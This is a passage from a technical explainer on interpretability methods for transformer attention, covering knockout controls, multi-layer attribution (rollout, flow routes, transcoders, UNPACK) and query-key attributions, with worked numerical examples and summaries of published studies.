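Setting α to 0 gives the full knockout, 1 gives the normal model, and higher values amplify the connection. In four of the eight models, the effect rose steadily with α, so a sudden breakdown at α = 0 is an unlikely explanation. In both Llama models, the effect dropped substantially at α = 3, which suggests that amplifying a connection works only up to a point.

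### Blocking other connections as controls

Another way to check a knockout is to block different connections in the same layers. If the knockout's effect comes from rescaling or general disruption, blocking those connections should also change the result.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used this design on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token from which the model reads the option's score. Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the correct name instead of the correct description. They chose layers 14 to 17 using two types of question, then tested the cuts on two others:

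| Connection blocked in layers 14 to 17 | Followed the name, swapped questions | Correct, original questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its option's name | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its option's description | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the question | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Marker to the text being judged | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| Marker to the other options | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| Name to its description | 76.9% | 89.7% |

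(The percentages for the original questions cover all four types.)

Blocking connections had large effects only for those to an option's own name and description, and the two effects went in opposite directions. The name and the description had opposing influences at the marker, so blocking one let the other dominate. Blocking the names hardly affected accuracy on the original questions, probably because the descriptions were enough to answer them.

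Rescaling alone can't explain the result, because blocking the question freed more attention than blocking the option's own name, yet changed nothing. In the middle layers, an average of 27 percent of the markers' attention went to the question, while the share going to the name peaked at about 12 percent. Khan and colleagues also blocked the connections between names and descriptions in all 28 layers, in either direction, and the model still followed the names. Information about the name is therefore unlikely to have reached the marker through the description.

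Cutting connections was also much more precise than removing heads. Replacing the outputs of the 80 most influential heads with their averages reduced the rate of following the name to 29.4 percent, but accuracy on the original questions fell from 90.3 to 41.9 percent, so those heads evidently had other functions too. The amount of attention a head gave to the names was unrelated to the effect of removing it, with a correlation of 0.01.

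Laya can read in both directions, and the questions were synthetic, so the particular layers are unlikely to carry over to ordinary language models. The design still applies to them, and other recent studies use similar controls. Floro and Benedetto blocked the unrelated group from attending to the cultural item, which raised the effect by 5 to 6 percent in the four instruction-tuned models instead of lowering it. They also applied the original knockout to 400 random choices of heads from the same layers, and none had as large an effect as the heads they had identified. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* chose 20 heads on half of its text pairs and tested them on the other half. Blocking them removed 33 to 59 percent of the difference between verdicts, compared with 2 to 9 percent for random heads.

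### Mamba and video models

Endy and colleagues also applied the basic method to Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a running state instead of using ordinary attention. In these models, one can still calculate each token's contribution to each later token and set it to zero. On 672 facts that all the models knew, blocking the subject tokens in the later middle layers lowered the answer's probability, as it did in GPT-2.

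Blocking the first token had a strong effect in GPT-2 but not in Mamba. Mamba has no softmax that makes weights sum to one, so removing a token doesn't increase the weights of the others. The difference supports the view that much of the first-token effect in transformers comes from normalized attention.

When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the correct answer's probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result remains unexplained, and it is as much a reason for caution as an intervention that breaks the model.

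*Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) used nine-layer knockout windows to trace information in video models from the frames to the question and then to the final token. It found that information could bypass narrower windows. A knockout can also change the task itself. In the paper, blocking the final token from attending to a wrong answer option raised the probability of the right one, probably because the model had fewer options to choose from.

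Kim and colleagues then tested whether the connections they had found were enough on their own. They kept those and blocked the rest, which left 42 percent of the attention connections in one 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a video benchmark was 51.2 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for the full model. When they kept the same number of randomly chosen connections, accuracy fell to 40.1 percent.

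## Tracing a concept back through several layers

A direct contribution covers only the last step of a concept's route. In the example head, much of the sentiment that the comma adds presumably came from "loved". The comma is an intermediate position that received the concept from earlier tokens, and a later head then read the concept from the comma as if it had originated there.

By the middle layers, almost every position contains information from earlier tokens. To find where the concept originated, we have to repeat the attribution at the comma, and perhaps again at the tokens that contributed to the comma's vector.

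### Sentiment at commas and names

Intermediate positions can matter as much as the original words. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories about two people's attitudes to parties. Each story ends with an invitation to a gala and words such as "John feels very", which the model has to complete with either "excited" or "nervous". The heads that attended mainly to the comma after phrases such as "John hates parties" wrote to the second "John" and to "feels". Later heads read those two tokens when producing the answer. The sentiment could therefore pass through two intermediate positions between "hates" and the last token.

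One experiment measured how much the commas mattered by replacing their value vectors with ones from a story with the opposite sentiment. It held the attention weights constant, because otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the commas.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in the model's preference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including commas | −75% |
| Phrases only, with the commas unchanged | −38% |
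| Commas only | −37% |

The phrases and the commas had nearly equal effects, even though the commas could only have got their sentiment from the phrases. An attribution that stopped after one step would give the commas about half the credit.

The model relied more on punctuation when more text followed the phrases. With no extra text, replacing the periods that ended the phrases had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases themselves. The ratio rose to 0.92 with 18 tokens of unrelated text and to 1.15 with 22 tokens.

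The effect was smaller on real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues took sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent. By that measure, almost half of the direction's effect passed through commas. But the model's preference for the right label fell by 71 percent in the first test and 18 percent in the second, which suggests a share of about a quarter. Accuracy changes only when a preference reverses, so a quarter is probably the better estimate.

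Other models use punctuation differently. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) zeroed the vectors of chosen tokens while models answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, zeroing almost everything except periods and question marks left performance high, while zeroing only those marks made it very low. In Gemma, the punctuation was sufficient in three layers but wasn't necessary in any of them.

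*LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that, in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the preceding text was easiest to reconstruct from the vectors of determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and hardest from those of nouns and adjectives. This shows where information about the text is available, but not whether later heads read it there, so we can't assume which tokens are intermediate positions.

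### Following the direction back one step

The comma contributes 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18 to the score at the full stop. To trace the 1.2 further back, we can apply the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O to v instead of to the comma's vector x (with the normalization factor from the actual run included):

f · v = (W_O W_V x) · v = x · w, where w = W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ v

This head turns the direction w into positive sentiment. Since w can differ greatly from v, we need to trace the dot product with w at the comma, not the sentiment score there.

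To divide that dot product among its sources, we repeat the full accounting at the comma, with w in place of v. Here is a made-up breakdown:

| Part of the comma's vector | Dot product with w | Contribution at the full stop (× 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| What an earlier head wrote from "loved" | 0.80 | 0.1200 |
| What earlier heads wrote from other tokens | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
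| MLP outputs and biases | 0.30 | 0.0450 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.1800 |

"Loved" now contributes to the full stop by two routes, 0.30 directly and 0.12 through the comma. Together they make up 89 percent of the example head's 0.474, compared with 63 percent after one step. The comma's own starting vector contributes less than 2 percent.

In general, a route through two heads contributes

a × a′ × (f′ · w)

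where a is the later head's attention weight on the intermediate position, and a′ and f′ are the earlier head's attention weight and transformed value for the original source. Each additional head multiplies in another weight and changes the direction again.

The number of possible routes grows quickly as routes pass through more heads. In GPT-2 small, a score at the twentieth token has 2,880 pairs of head and source token, but about 2 million routes through two heads in different layers. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle this growth and the MLPs.

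### Attention rollout

An early approach multiplied attention weights across layers and ignored the vectors. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced this method, attention rollout, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It usually averages a layer's heads into one matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that position i puts on position j. It then adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward, and multiplies the layers together:

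Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

To get each entry of R, we multiply the weights along every route from one token to one later position, then add up the results for all the routes. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains this with a small example.

Rollout has the same faults as raw attention weights, and multiplying the weights across layers can make these faults worse. Suppose a layer's average weights at the full stop equal the example head's, and one layer earlier the comma puts 0.40 of its attention on "loved". The route from "loved" through the comma then scores 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.015. The first token can attend only to itself, so its entry in the earlier layer is 1, and it scores 0.5 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.35. This attention sink therefore scores about 23 times as high as the route from "loved", although its vector carries almost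 no sentiment.

The equal split between attention and the residual stream is also arbitrary. In BERT-base, the share from other positions is about 22 percent, based on Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and gives a route the value of its smallest weight. It uses the same weights as rollout, so it also can't distinguish a sink from a useful source. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still applies rollout to regression models, but interprets the result only as propagation through attention, because rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, normalization and MLPs.

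### The indirect-object task

Researchers usually test multi-layer methods on a task whose routes they already know well, called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues used interventions to find a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this in GPT-2 small. Simplified, it works like this:

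1. Previous-token heads record at each position which token came just before it.
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has already appeared. The induction heads use the record of previous tokens to find the place after the first "John".
3. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information from the second "John" to the last position.
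4. Name mover heads at the last position then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" into the prediction.

The S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend. A method that follows only the vectors moved by attention can trace "Mary" back through a name mover, but it can't explain why the name mover attended to "Mary".

### Information Flow Routes

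Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, replaced rollout's attention weights with a comparison of the vectors that heads actually move. They treat the model as a graph and search it backward from a prediction:

1. Run the model once. Create a node for the residual stream at every token after each attention block, and another after each whole layer.
2. Draw an edge for every vector added at a node. These are the weighted vector a_j f_j from each head and source, the MLP's output, and the vector that was already there.
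3. Score each edge by its importance to the node it enters. Add up the scores of all heads that connect the same two nodes.
4. Start at the last position, after the last layer. Keep every incoming edge whose importance is above a threshold τ, along with the node it came from.
5. Repeat step 4 at each node just added, until the search reaches the input tokens.

The importance formula comes from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. If the vectors z₁, z₂ and so on add up to y, then

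proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) ÷ the sum of the proximities of all the vectors

The L1 norm of a vector y, written ‖y‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A vector is important if removing it from y would make this norm much smaller. Its importance is zero if removing it would leave the norm unchanged or make it larger.

The search is cheap because it needs only one run of the model. On 50 indirect-object prompts, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated method based on activation patching. The routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, plus some general-purpose heads that also appeared on control prompts with three different names. (Flow routes and patching don't always agree.)

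**No target direction.** The main limit for tracing a concept is that the importance scores never use the concept direction. Suppose three vectors add up to y = (3, 1), and the second number represents sentiment:

| Vector | Proximity to y | Importance | Amount added to sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 75% | +1 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 25% | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0% | +1 |

The last vector adds as much sentiment as the one with 75 percent of the importance, but its importance is zero, so the search would drop it and everything behind it. The search would keep (2, −1), which lowers the sentiment score, and the importance score wouldn't show that the effect was negative. Flow routes therefore map where a position's whole vector came from. We could use them to find candidate routes for a concept, but we would still have to measure the concept along each one.

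The threshold applies to each edge separately, and was between 0.01 and 0.04 in Ferrando and Voita's experiments. A route of four edges, each with an importance of 0.1, would pass even though the product of their importances is only 0.0001. Conversely, if a source makes many small contributions through different heads or positions, all of them could fall below the threshold and be lost. The method also treats each MLP as one edge but divides attention among heads and sources, and Ferrando and Voita note that MLPs usually score higher than heads for this reason.

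Even without a target direction, the graph can show whether a punctuation mark is a plausible intermediate position. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found a cluster of 826 tokens whose vectors received almost nothing from attention or MLPs except in the first and last few layers. Of these, 823 were the first period in a text. Until the last three layers, these periods played the same role for later tokens as the marker at the start of the text. This was true even of the period in "St. Thomas". A period that receives almost nothing in the middle layers can't be collecting information about sentiment there, however much attention it gets.

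*Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) gives causal evidence for groups of flow routes. It studied two models that write music as text and looked for the connections they use to predict the root of a final chord. Yu and Xia replaced the fixed threshold with a search that repeatedly adds the strongest connection leading into the part of the graph already selected, until it has reached every token.

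The selected connections made up less than 6 percent of those between different tokens. Setting their attention weights to zero, without rescaling the others, removed most of both models' ability to predict the right chord. Removing the same number of random connections changed almost nothing. Random connections are a lenient control, though, since most of them are probably weak. Removing the whole selection at once also doesn't show that each route in it mattered.

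### Recursive direct feature attribution

If we freeze the attention weights and the normalization factors, we can carry a particular concept backward instead of whole vectors. Kissane and colleagues did this for directions learned by sparse autoencoders, which they call features. Their method, recursive direct feature attribution, works in steps:

1. Choose a feature of an attention layer's output that is active at some destination.
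2. Divide the feature's activation among the source positions that the layer read, using attention weights from the actual run.
3. Choose a source position and divide its contribution among the features in the residual stream there.
4. For one of these features, calculate how much each earlier attention layer and MLP contributed.
5. If an attention layer contributed, divide its output into features, choose one, make the source position the new destination and return to step 2.

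One example uses GPT-2 small and the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". For one feature in layer 10 at the final piece of "isn't", "is" contributed 0.52, compared with 0.31 from "friend" and 0.11 from "Dave". One of the features at "is" was then traced back to the attention output in layer 2, where a feature detects that the previous token was "Dave". Information about the name had therefore passed through the position of "is".

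This example also shows how narrow a single trace can be. The traced feature at "is" accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.52, and reconstruction error, the part the autoencoder didn't reconstruct, accounted for 0.13. The largest contribution to the traced feature came from the MLP in layer 5, and the trace can't continue through an MLP because MLPs are nonlinear.

We can trace a single concept direction without autoencoders by carrying w back as in the comma example and adding up the contributions of all routes at once. In practice, this is a backward pass like those used in training, except that we treat the attention weights and normalization factors as constants. If we also treat the MLPs' outputs as constants, the result covers exactly the routes that pass through attention heads and the residual stream.

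### Getting through the MLPs

One solution is to replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using only a few active features at a time. An active feature's strength depends linearly on the transcoder's input, so we can divide that strength among the vectors that add up to the input, then trace those vectors back through earlier layers.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, proved that when attention is fixed, the contributions at the ends of these routes add up exactly to the target's activation. The ends are the word and position embeddings and the errors left by the autoencoders and transcoders. The target can be any internal feature or an output token. They also dropped weak features during the backward pass, so that a dropped feature couldn't pass contributions on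 to earlier ones. On 20 indirect-object prompts, this preserved more of the answer's logit than dropping features afterward, for the same number of features.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used the same linearity to build attribution graphs. Its cross-layer transcoders read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Error nodes add back the remaining difference at each MLP so that the result matches the original model on a given prompt. The weight of an edge between two features is the first feature's activation times its effect on the second, summed over every route through attention heads and the residual stream.

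*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses attribution graphs to study linear probes, which makes it the closest match for tracing a concept score. Each edge in an attribution graph combines all the routes between two features, so the graph shows which token positions are involved but not which heads carried the information. To identify the heads, we would have to split the edge into separate routes.

Freezing attention also hides any effect a token has on attention weights. In one example, an 18-layer model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already supplied. The graph showed strong routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, "DAG", but little influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" mainly affected where the model attended.

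### UNPACK

UNPACK also follows routes through the attention scores. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) starts from the observation that attention heads and MLPs both compute a set of scores and use them to weight a set of vectors. A head's vectors come from source positions, while each neuron in an MLP has its own fixed vector, and the neuron's activation determines how much of that vector the MLP adds.

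UNPACK needs one run of the original model and no transcoders. It starts with each component's direct contribution to a target, called the component's credit. Chen and colleagues use the logit of an output token as the target, but a concept score could be used in the same way. UNPACK then passes each component's credit back in two stages.

**Dividing credit among sources.** Each source position gets a share of a head's credit proportional to a_j (f_j · d). At the first step, d is the target direction, so this is the same projection as before. At earlier layers, d is the output that the whole attention block wrote at that position.

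**Dividing credit among branches.** Each source's credit then splits into three equal parts:

| Branch | Which components receive the credit | In proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Those that wrote at the source | Their contribution to the attention score |
| Query | Those that wrote at the destination | Their contribution to the attention score |
| Value | Those that wrote at the source | Their contribution to the value vector |

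For an MLP, the credit goes first to the neurons and then to the components that supplied each neuron's input. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. Summing the credit at each position gives a score for every input token, and the individual routes show which heads and branches the credit passed through.

Splitting the attribution equally among the key, the query and the value is a convention that nothing in the model determines. An attribution with frozen attention treats the attention weights as fixed, so it would give everything to the value branch.

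A larger problem for tracing a concept is that UNPACK's value branch doesn't use the concept direction w after the first step. Suppose the comma's value vector is (3, 1), the sum of (3, 0) from "film" and (0, 1) from "loved", and the later head turns only the second number into sentiment. UNPACK gives "film" 90 percent of the value branch's credit because "film" supplied most of the vector. Carrying w back would give all the credit to "loved". UNPACK's routes therefore show how the model built the vectors it used, which may differ from how the concept got into them.

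### Tests of UNPACK

Chen and colleagues first tested how well the method measures the connection between two components. For attention, they measured the connection by how much the earlier component's contributions to the later head's attention scores varied across source positions, because adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the attention weights. For MLPs, they used the length of the earlier component's contribution to the neurons' inputs.

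They compared these scores with the rise in perplexity after cutting off a component's output to later attention or later MLPs. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average Spearman correlation among components in the same layer was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. This strong agreement supports the measure of single connections, but it doesn't test the multi-layer routes because they calculated the scores before passing any credit backward.

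The indirect-object task tests those routes more directly. UNPACK can start from any component instead of the final prediction, which Chen and colleagues call rerooting. They rerooted at heads in the known circuit and ranked the earlier heads that supplied each branch:

| Known connection | Branch | Median rank | How often UNPACK found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
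| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

The results for each branch also matched the earlier findings. In the name movers' key branch, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10. A score without separate branches couldn't have shown this difference.

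These rankings exclude the heads in layer 0, the first layer, which otherwise received much of the credit. When Chen and colleagues rerooted at the name movers, five layer-0 heads together received 55 percent of the credit, and the S-inhibition head with the most credit received 1.5 percent.

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts so that no name was repeated, which removes the need for duplicate detection. One duplicate-token head in layer 3 lost 95 percent of the credit it had received from the S-inhibition heads, while the top layer-0 head's share rose from 13.9 to 14.4 percent. They think the layer-0 heads work like a bias, adding something to every prompt regardless of the task.

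A component can therefore score high just because it is always active. For sentiment, we could run the same trace on a prompt with "saw" instead of "loved" and look at the difference in credit. This requires a suitable neutral prompt, and Chen and colleagues point out that some tasks don't have one.

They also tested whether the credit depends on the target. On the control prompts with three different names, the third name received 23.9 percent of the positive credit when it was the target and 8.7 percent when the target was an unrelated name. Information Flow Routes gave it 7.2 percent in both cases, as expected from a method with no target direction.

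On the original prompts, with "John" as the target, the first "John" received 22.2 percent and the second 7.3 percent. Simple copying would probably have favored both, since the token is the same. The second mention's lower figure fits the known circuit, which uses that mention to suppress the name.

The two methods performed about equally well on a general test. On 300 ordinary sentences, Chen and colleagues erased the input tokens one by one, starting from either the highest or the lowest score, and compared how quickly the probability of the predicted word fell. The average gap in probability between the two orders was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, and about zero for a random ranking. Ignoring the target seems to do little harm when the aim is to find tokens that matter to the prediction overall.

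### When positive and negative terms cancel

Cancellation is a greater problem over several layers than in a single head. Suppose a head receives +0.30 from one source and −0.28 from another, for a total of 0.02. If a method divides the head's credit according to each source's share of the total, the sources get 15 and −14 times that credit. The next step then divides these inflated amounts.

UNPACK limits this by keeping the denominator at or above 80 percent of the sum of the absolute values. Here, the denominator becomes 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.464, and the sources get 0.65 and −0.60 of the credit. In a test on 15 prompts, the token ranking was no better than chance without a limit. With limits from 20 to 200 percent, the ranking passed on every prompt, so the exact limit seems to matter little for rankings.

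With the limit, the two shares add up to 0.04 instead of 1, so that step discards most of the head's credit. UNPACK's token scores are therefore better for ranking tokens than for measuring what fraction of a concept came from each one.

Carrying a direction back with frozen attention avoids the division. It would give +0.30 and −0.28, and the parts would still add up to the total. But a part can still be a very large percentage of that total. Ge and colleagues traced a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. Just after an inner bracket had closed, while an outer one was still open, the opening brackets contributed 314 percent of the feature's activation, and the closing bracket canceled most of that contribution.

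Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values to decide which parts of a graph to keep, although the edges have signs. Two strong routes with opposite effects can therefore both stay in the graph, even if their effects nearly cancel.

### How errors grow with depth

If attention, normalization and MLP activations are all fixed at their actual values, the linear accounting stays exact at any depth. The contributions describe the run that took place, but they become less reliable for predicting what would happen if we changed an early token, because the change could alter attention weights and activations in every later layer.

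Transcoders also add errors. Ameisen and colleagues changed one feature in the 18-layer model and compared the effects in the original model with those in the replacement model built for that prompt. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, and the similarity fell in later layers. They had frozen attention in both models, so changes in attention can't explain the difference.

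The graphs still gave a fair guide to which features affected which others. Across 20 prompts, the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature on the second's activation. That test compared only the sizes of the effects, not their signs. Error nodes also have no inputs, so any part of a concept traced back to one can't be traced further. A longer route passes through more MLPs, so it has more chances to end at an error node.

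Leaving out weak routes causes a different kind of error. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in text about an image, and traced their answers back through both the models' layers and the words they had already written. In one example, an officer's cap was important to the answer, but direct attribution ranked the image patch showing the cap 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to second, because many weak routes through words such as "wearing" and "badge" had carried most of its influence.

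Adding up all the routes doesn't require listing them. If W is a matrix of direct contributions between tokens, its square covers all two-step routes, its cube covers all three-step routes, and so on. Yuan and colleagues calculate the whole sum at once as

(I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where γ controls how much longer routes count. Their contributions are all positive and measure agreement with each token's total update, so the formula would need signed contributions along the right directions before it could trace a concept. The frozen-attention backward pass already provides such a sum for routes through attention, and we need to list individual routes only when we want to know which heads and intermediate positions were involved.

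We can then test the largest routes by cutting them. In the made-up example, "loved" contributes 0.12 through the comma. We could remove what the earlier head writes from "loved" to the comma, leave the direct route open, and run the rest of the model normally. If the later head were the comma's only route to the full stop and everything else stayed the same, the score would fall by 0.12. A very different result would mean that the cut also affected other routes, an MLP, or where the later head attends.

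## Why the head attended to that token

Attribution with frozen attention treats every attention weight as fixed, but a concept score may be high because of those weights. Suppose a head processes the restaurant review "The food was great but the service was awful. The food" and writes to the position of the last word. The dot product of its transformed value with the positive-sentiment direction is 2.0 at "great" and −2.0 at "awful". The head puts 80 percent of its attention on "great" and 20 percent on "awful", so it adds 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 to the sentiment score. If the last word is "service" instead, the weights swap and the head adds −1.2.

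"Great" and "awful" have the same transformed values in both versions, because the causal mask keeps the last word from affecting earlier positions. The last word therefore changed the head's contribution by 2.4 without supplying any sentiment. Frozen attention attributes the head's whole contribution to "great" and "awful" and none of it to "food".

A concept can also increase a head's attention to the token it comes from. If a head's queries match the keys of emotional words, the sentiment of "loved" affects both what the head moves and how much it moves. UNPACK assigns these effects a fixed share of the credit through its key and query branches, but we can also measure them.

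### A value term, an attention term and an interaction

Take two prompts whose tokens line up. Let a_j and f_j be a head's attention weights and transformed values in one prompt, and let Δa_j and Δf_j be the changes from that prompt to the other. The head's output then changes by

Δoutput = Σ a_j Δf_j + Σ Δa_j f_j + Σ Δa_j Δf_j

The value term, Σ a_j Δf_j, is the change if only the transformed values changed. The attention term, Σ Δa_j f_j, is the change if only the attention weights changed. The interaction, Σ Δa_j Δf_j, appears only when both change. Taking the dot product of each term with v splits the change in the concept score into the same three parts.

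Suppose a head has only two sources, the first token and a verb, and the verb is "saw" in one prompt and "loved" in the other:

| Source | Weight with "saw" | Weight with "loved" | Dot product with "saw" | Dot product with "loved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The head adds 0.05 to the score in the "saw" prompt and 1.20 in the "loved" prompt, a difference of 1.15:

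- value term: 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25
- attention term: 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15
- interaction: 0.30 × 2.5 = 0.75

Nearly two thirds of the difference is interaction. "Loved" has more sentiment to move and also gets more attention, and neither change alone would have had much effect. Nothing in the model determines how to divide the interaction between the value and attention terms. Attention accounts for 13 percent of the difference if we add all the interaction to the value term, and 78 percent if we add it all to the attention term. The split by averages used earlier for "loved" and "saw" gives half to each.

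There is also no unique way to divide the attention term among sources, because the weights sum to one and so their changes sum to zero. If we raised both dot products in the "saw" prompt by 1.0, the total attention term would still be 0.15, but the verb's part would rise from 0.15 to 0.45 and the first token's would fall from 0 to −0.30. It is therefore safer to report the attention term for a whole head. The other weights grow after a knockout for the same reason, since the total must remain one.

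### Query-key attributions

The decomposition measures how much a change in attention mattered, but not what caused it. To find the cause, we have to look at the attention scores before the softmax. In the example, the odds of attending to the verb rather than the first token rose from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six, so the verb's score relative to the first token's rose by the natural logarithm of six, about 1.79.

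The score depends linearly on the destination's vector when the source's is fixed, and vice versa. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic used this to explain scores. They describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, plus a bias and a reconstruction error, and multiply out the two sums:

score = Σ_m Σ_n (W_Q q_m) · (W_K k_n) / √d

Here q_m is one part of the destination's vector, k_n is one part of the source's vector, W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, and d is the head's dimension. Each pair of destination and source parts contributes a number, and these numbers, with the normalization factor included, add up exactly to the score.

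The same expansion works for a single concept direction. With the destination's vector x fixed, the score at a source is the dot product of the source's vector with

u = W_Kᵀ W_Q x / √d

Each unit of concept score at the source then adds v · u to the attention score. Suppose v · u is 0.5 and the concept score is 4.0 at "loved" and 0.5 at "saw". The difference in sentiment adds 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 to the verb's attention score, nearly all of the 1.79. In that case, the head would have attended to the verb because of its sentiment.

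Kamath and colleagues decide which heads to examine by calculating head loadings, the amount each head contributed to each connection in an attribution graph. They place features at every layer so that each connection crosses only one attention layer and they don't have to separate routes through several heads. However, connections through MLPs are then no longer linear as they were with transcoders, so the results may apply only to the prompt being studied.

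One of their examples shows why tracing what heads write isn't always enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when the question said red. Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to one for discordant statements. Both received strong input from "banana", largely from generic noun features. The inputs differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

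What the researchers call concordance heads carried the information in the yellow prompt, and discordance heads carried it in the red one. The combination of yellow and banana features raised the concordance heads' attention from the color word to "banana" and lowered the discordance heads' attention. Red and banana features had the opposite effect. The trace pointed to "banana" in both cases, although the color word had determined the answer by directing attention.

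To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a yellow feature and added a red one, but only in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. This is strong evidence for these prompts, but it is unclear how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

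In another example, heads attended to a token because of a concept represented there. Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An ordinary trace attributes this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the heads attended to it. Query-key attributions showed that the relevant heads responded to names in general and to features for the name of an aunt or uncle in particular. Removing those features from the keys at "Sally" made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

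Getting this effect required intervening on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. Freezing the attention of all other heads cut the number needed by more than half. Without the freezing, later heads had apparently compensated for the intervention by attending to "Sally" when they normally wouldn't, as in other cases of self-repair.

Query-key attributions have other limits as well:

- They explain individual scores, but the softmax compares scores across positions. A head may attend to "loved" because something lowered the score of every other word. The attributions cover those positions too, but researchers still have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.
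- Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions. Part of the score then comes from position information that isn't in the residual stream, and the published examples mostly ignore it.
- Reconstruction errors can still cut a trace short. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, features for a correct answer drew attention to option B. Errors then hid much of what had produced those features.

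Where a head attends and what it moves may also be hard to study separately. In *Progress on Attention*, an update they describe as preliminary, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacement features for attention layers in an 18-layer model. Each feature could learn both what to move and how to mix the heads' attention patterns. These features were easier to interpret than ones trained without regard to attention, and usually reproduced the layer at least as well. One tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its output changed sign at the reversal. Assigning each feature to a single head made the results worse, which suggests that explaining one head's attention will often give only part of the answer.

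### Low-dimensional signals that cause attention

Query-key attributions depend on trained autoencoders. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella instead get their directions from the model's own weights. They combine a head's query and key matrices into one matrix and apply a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the score as

score = Σ_k σ_k (x_dest · l_k)(r_k · x_source)

Each term pairs a direction l_k at the destination with a direction r_k at the source, and σ_k is the pair's strength. (The division by √d can go into σ_k.) In GPT-2 small, each head has up to 64 pairs.

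Most of these pairs matter little on any one prompt. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), Franco and Crovella used 256 indirect-object prompts to study cases where a head put more than half its attention on one source other than the first token. They set aside the largest group of pairs that together added nothing to the score. Usually 20 or fewer pairs remained, and often just two or three. They could then check which earlier heads had written along those directions, without a second prompt or any intervention.

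In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella ask what causes a head to attend to a source token. They look for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head wouldn't have attended to the source if those components hadn't written along those directions. They call what the components write along those directions a signal. Intervening on the signals changed the models' performance while barely changing the direction of the residual stream. They also found signals that control attention sinks, at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B.

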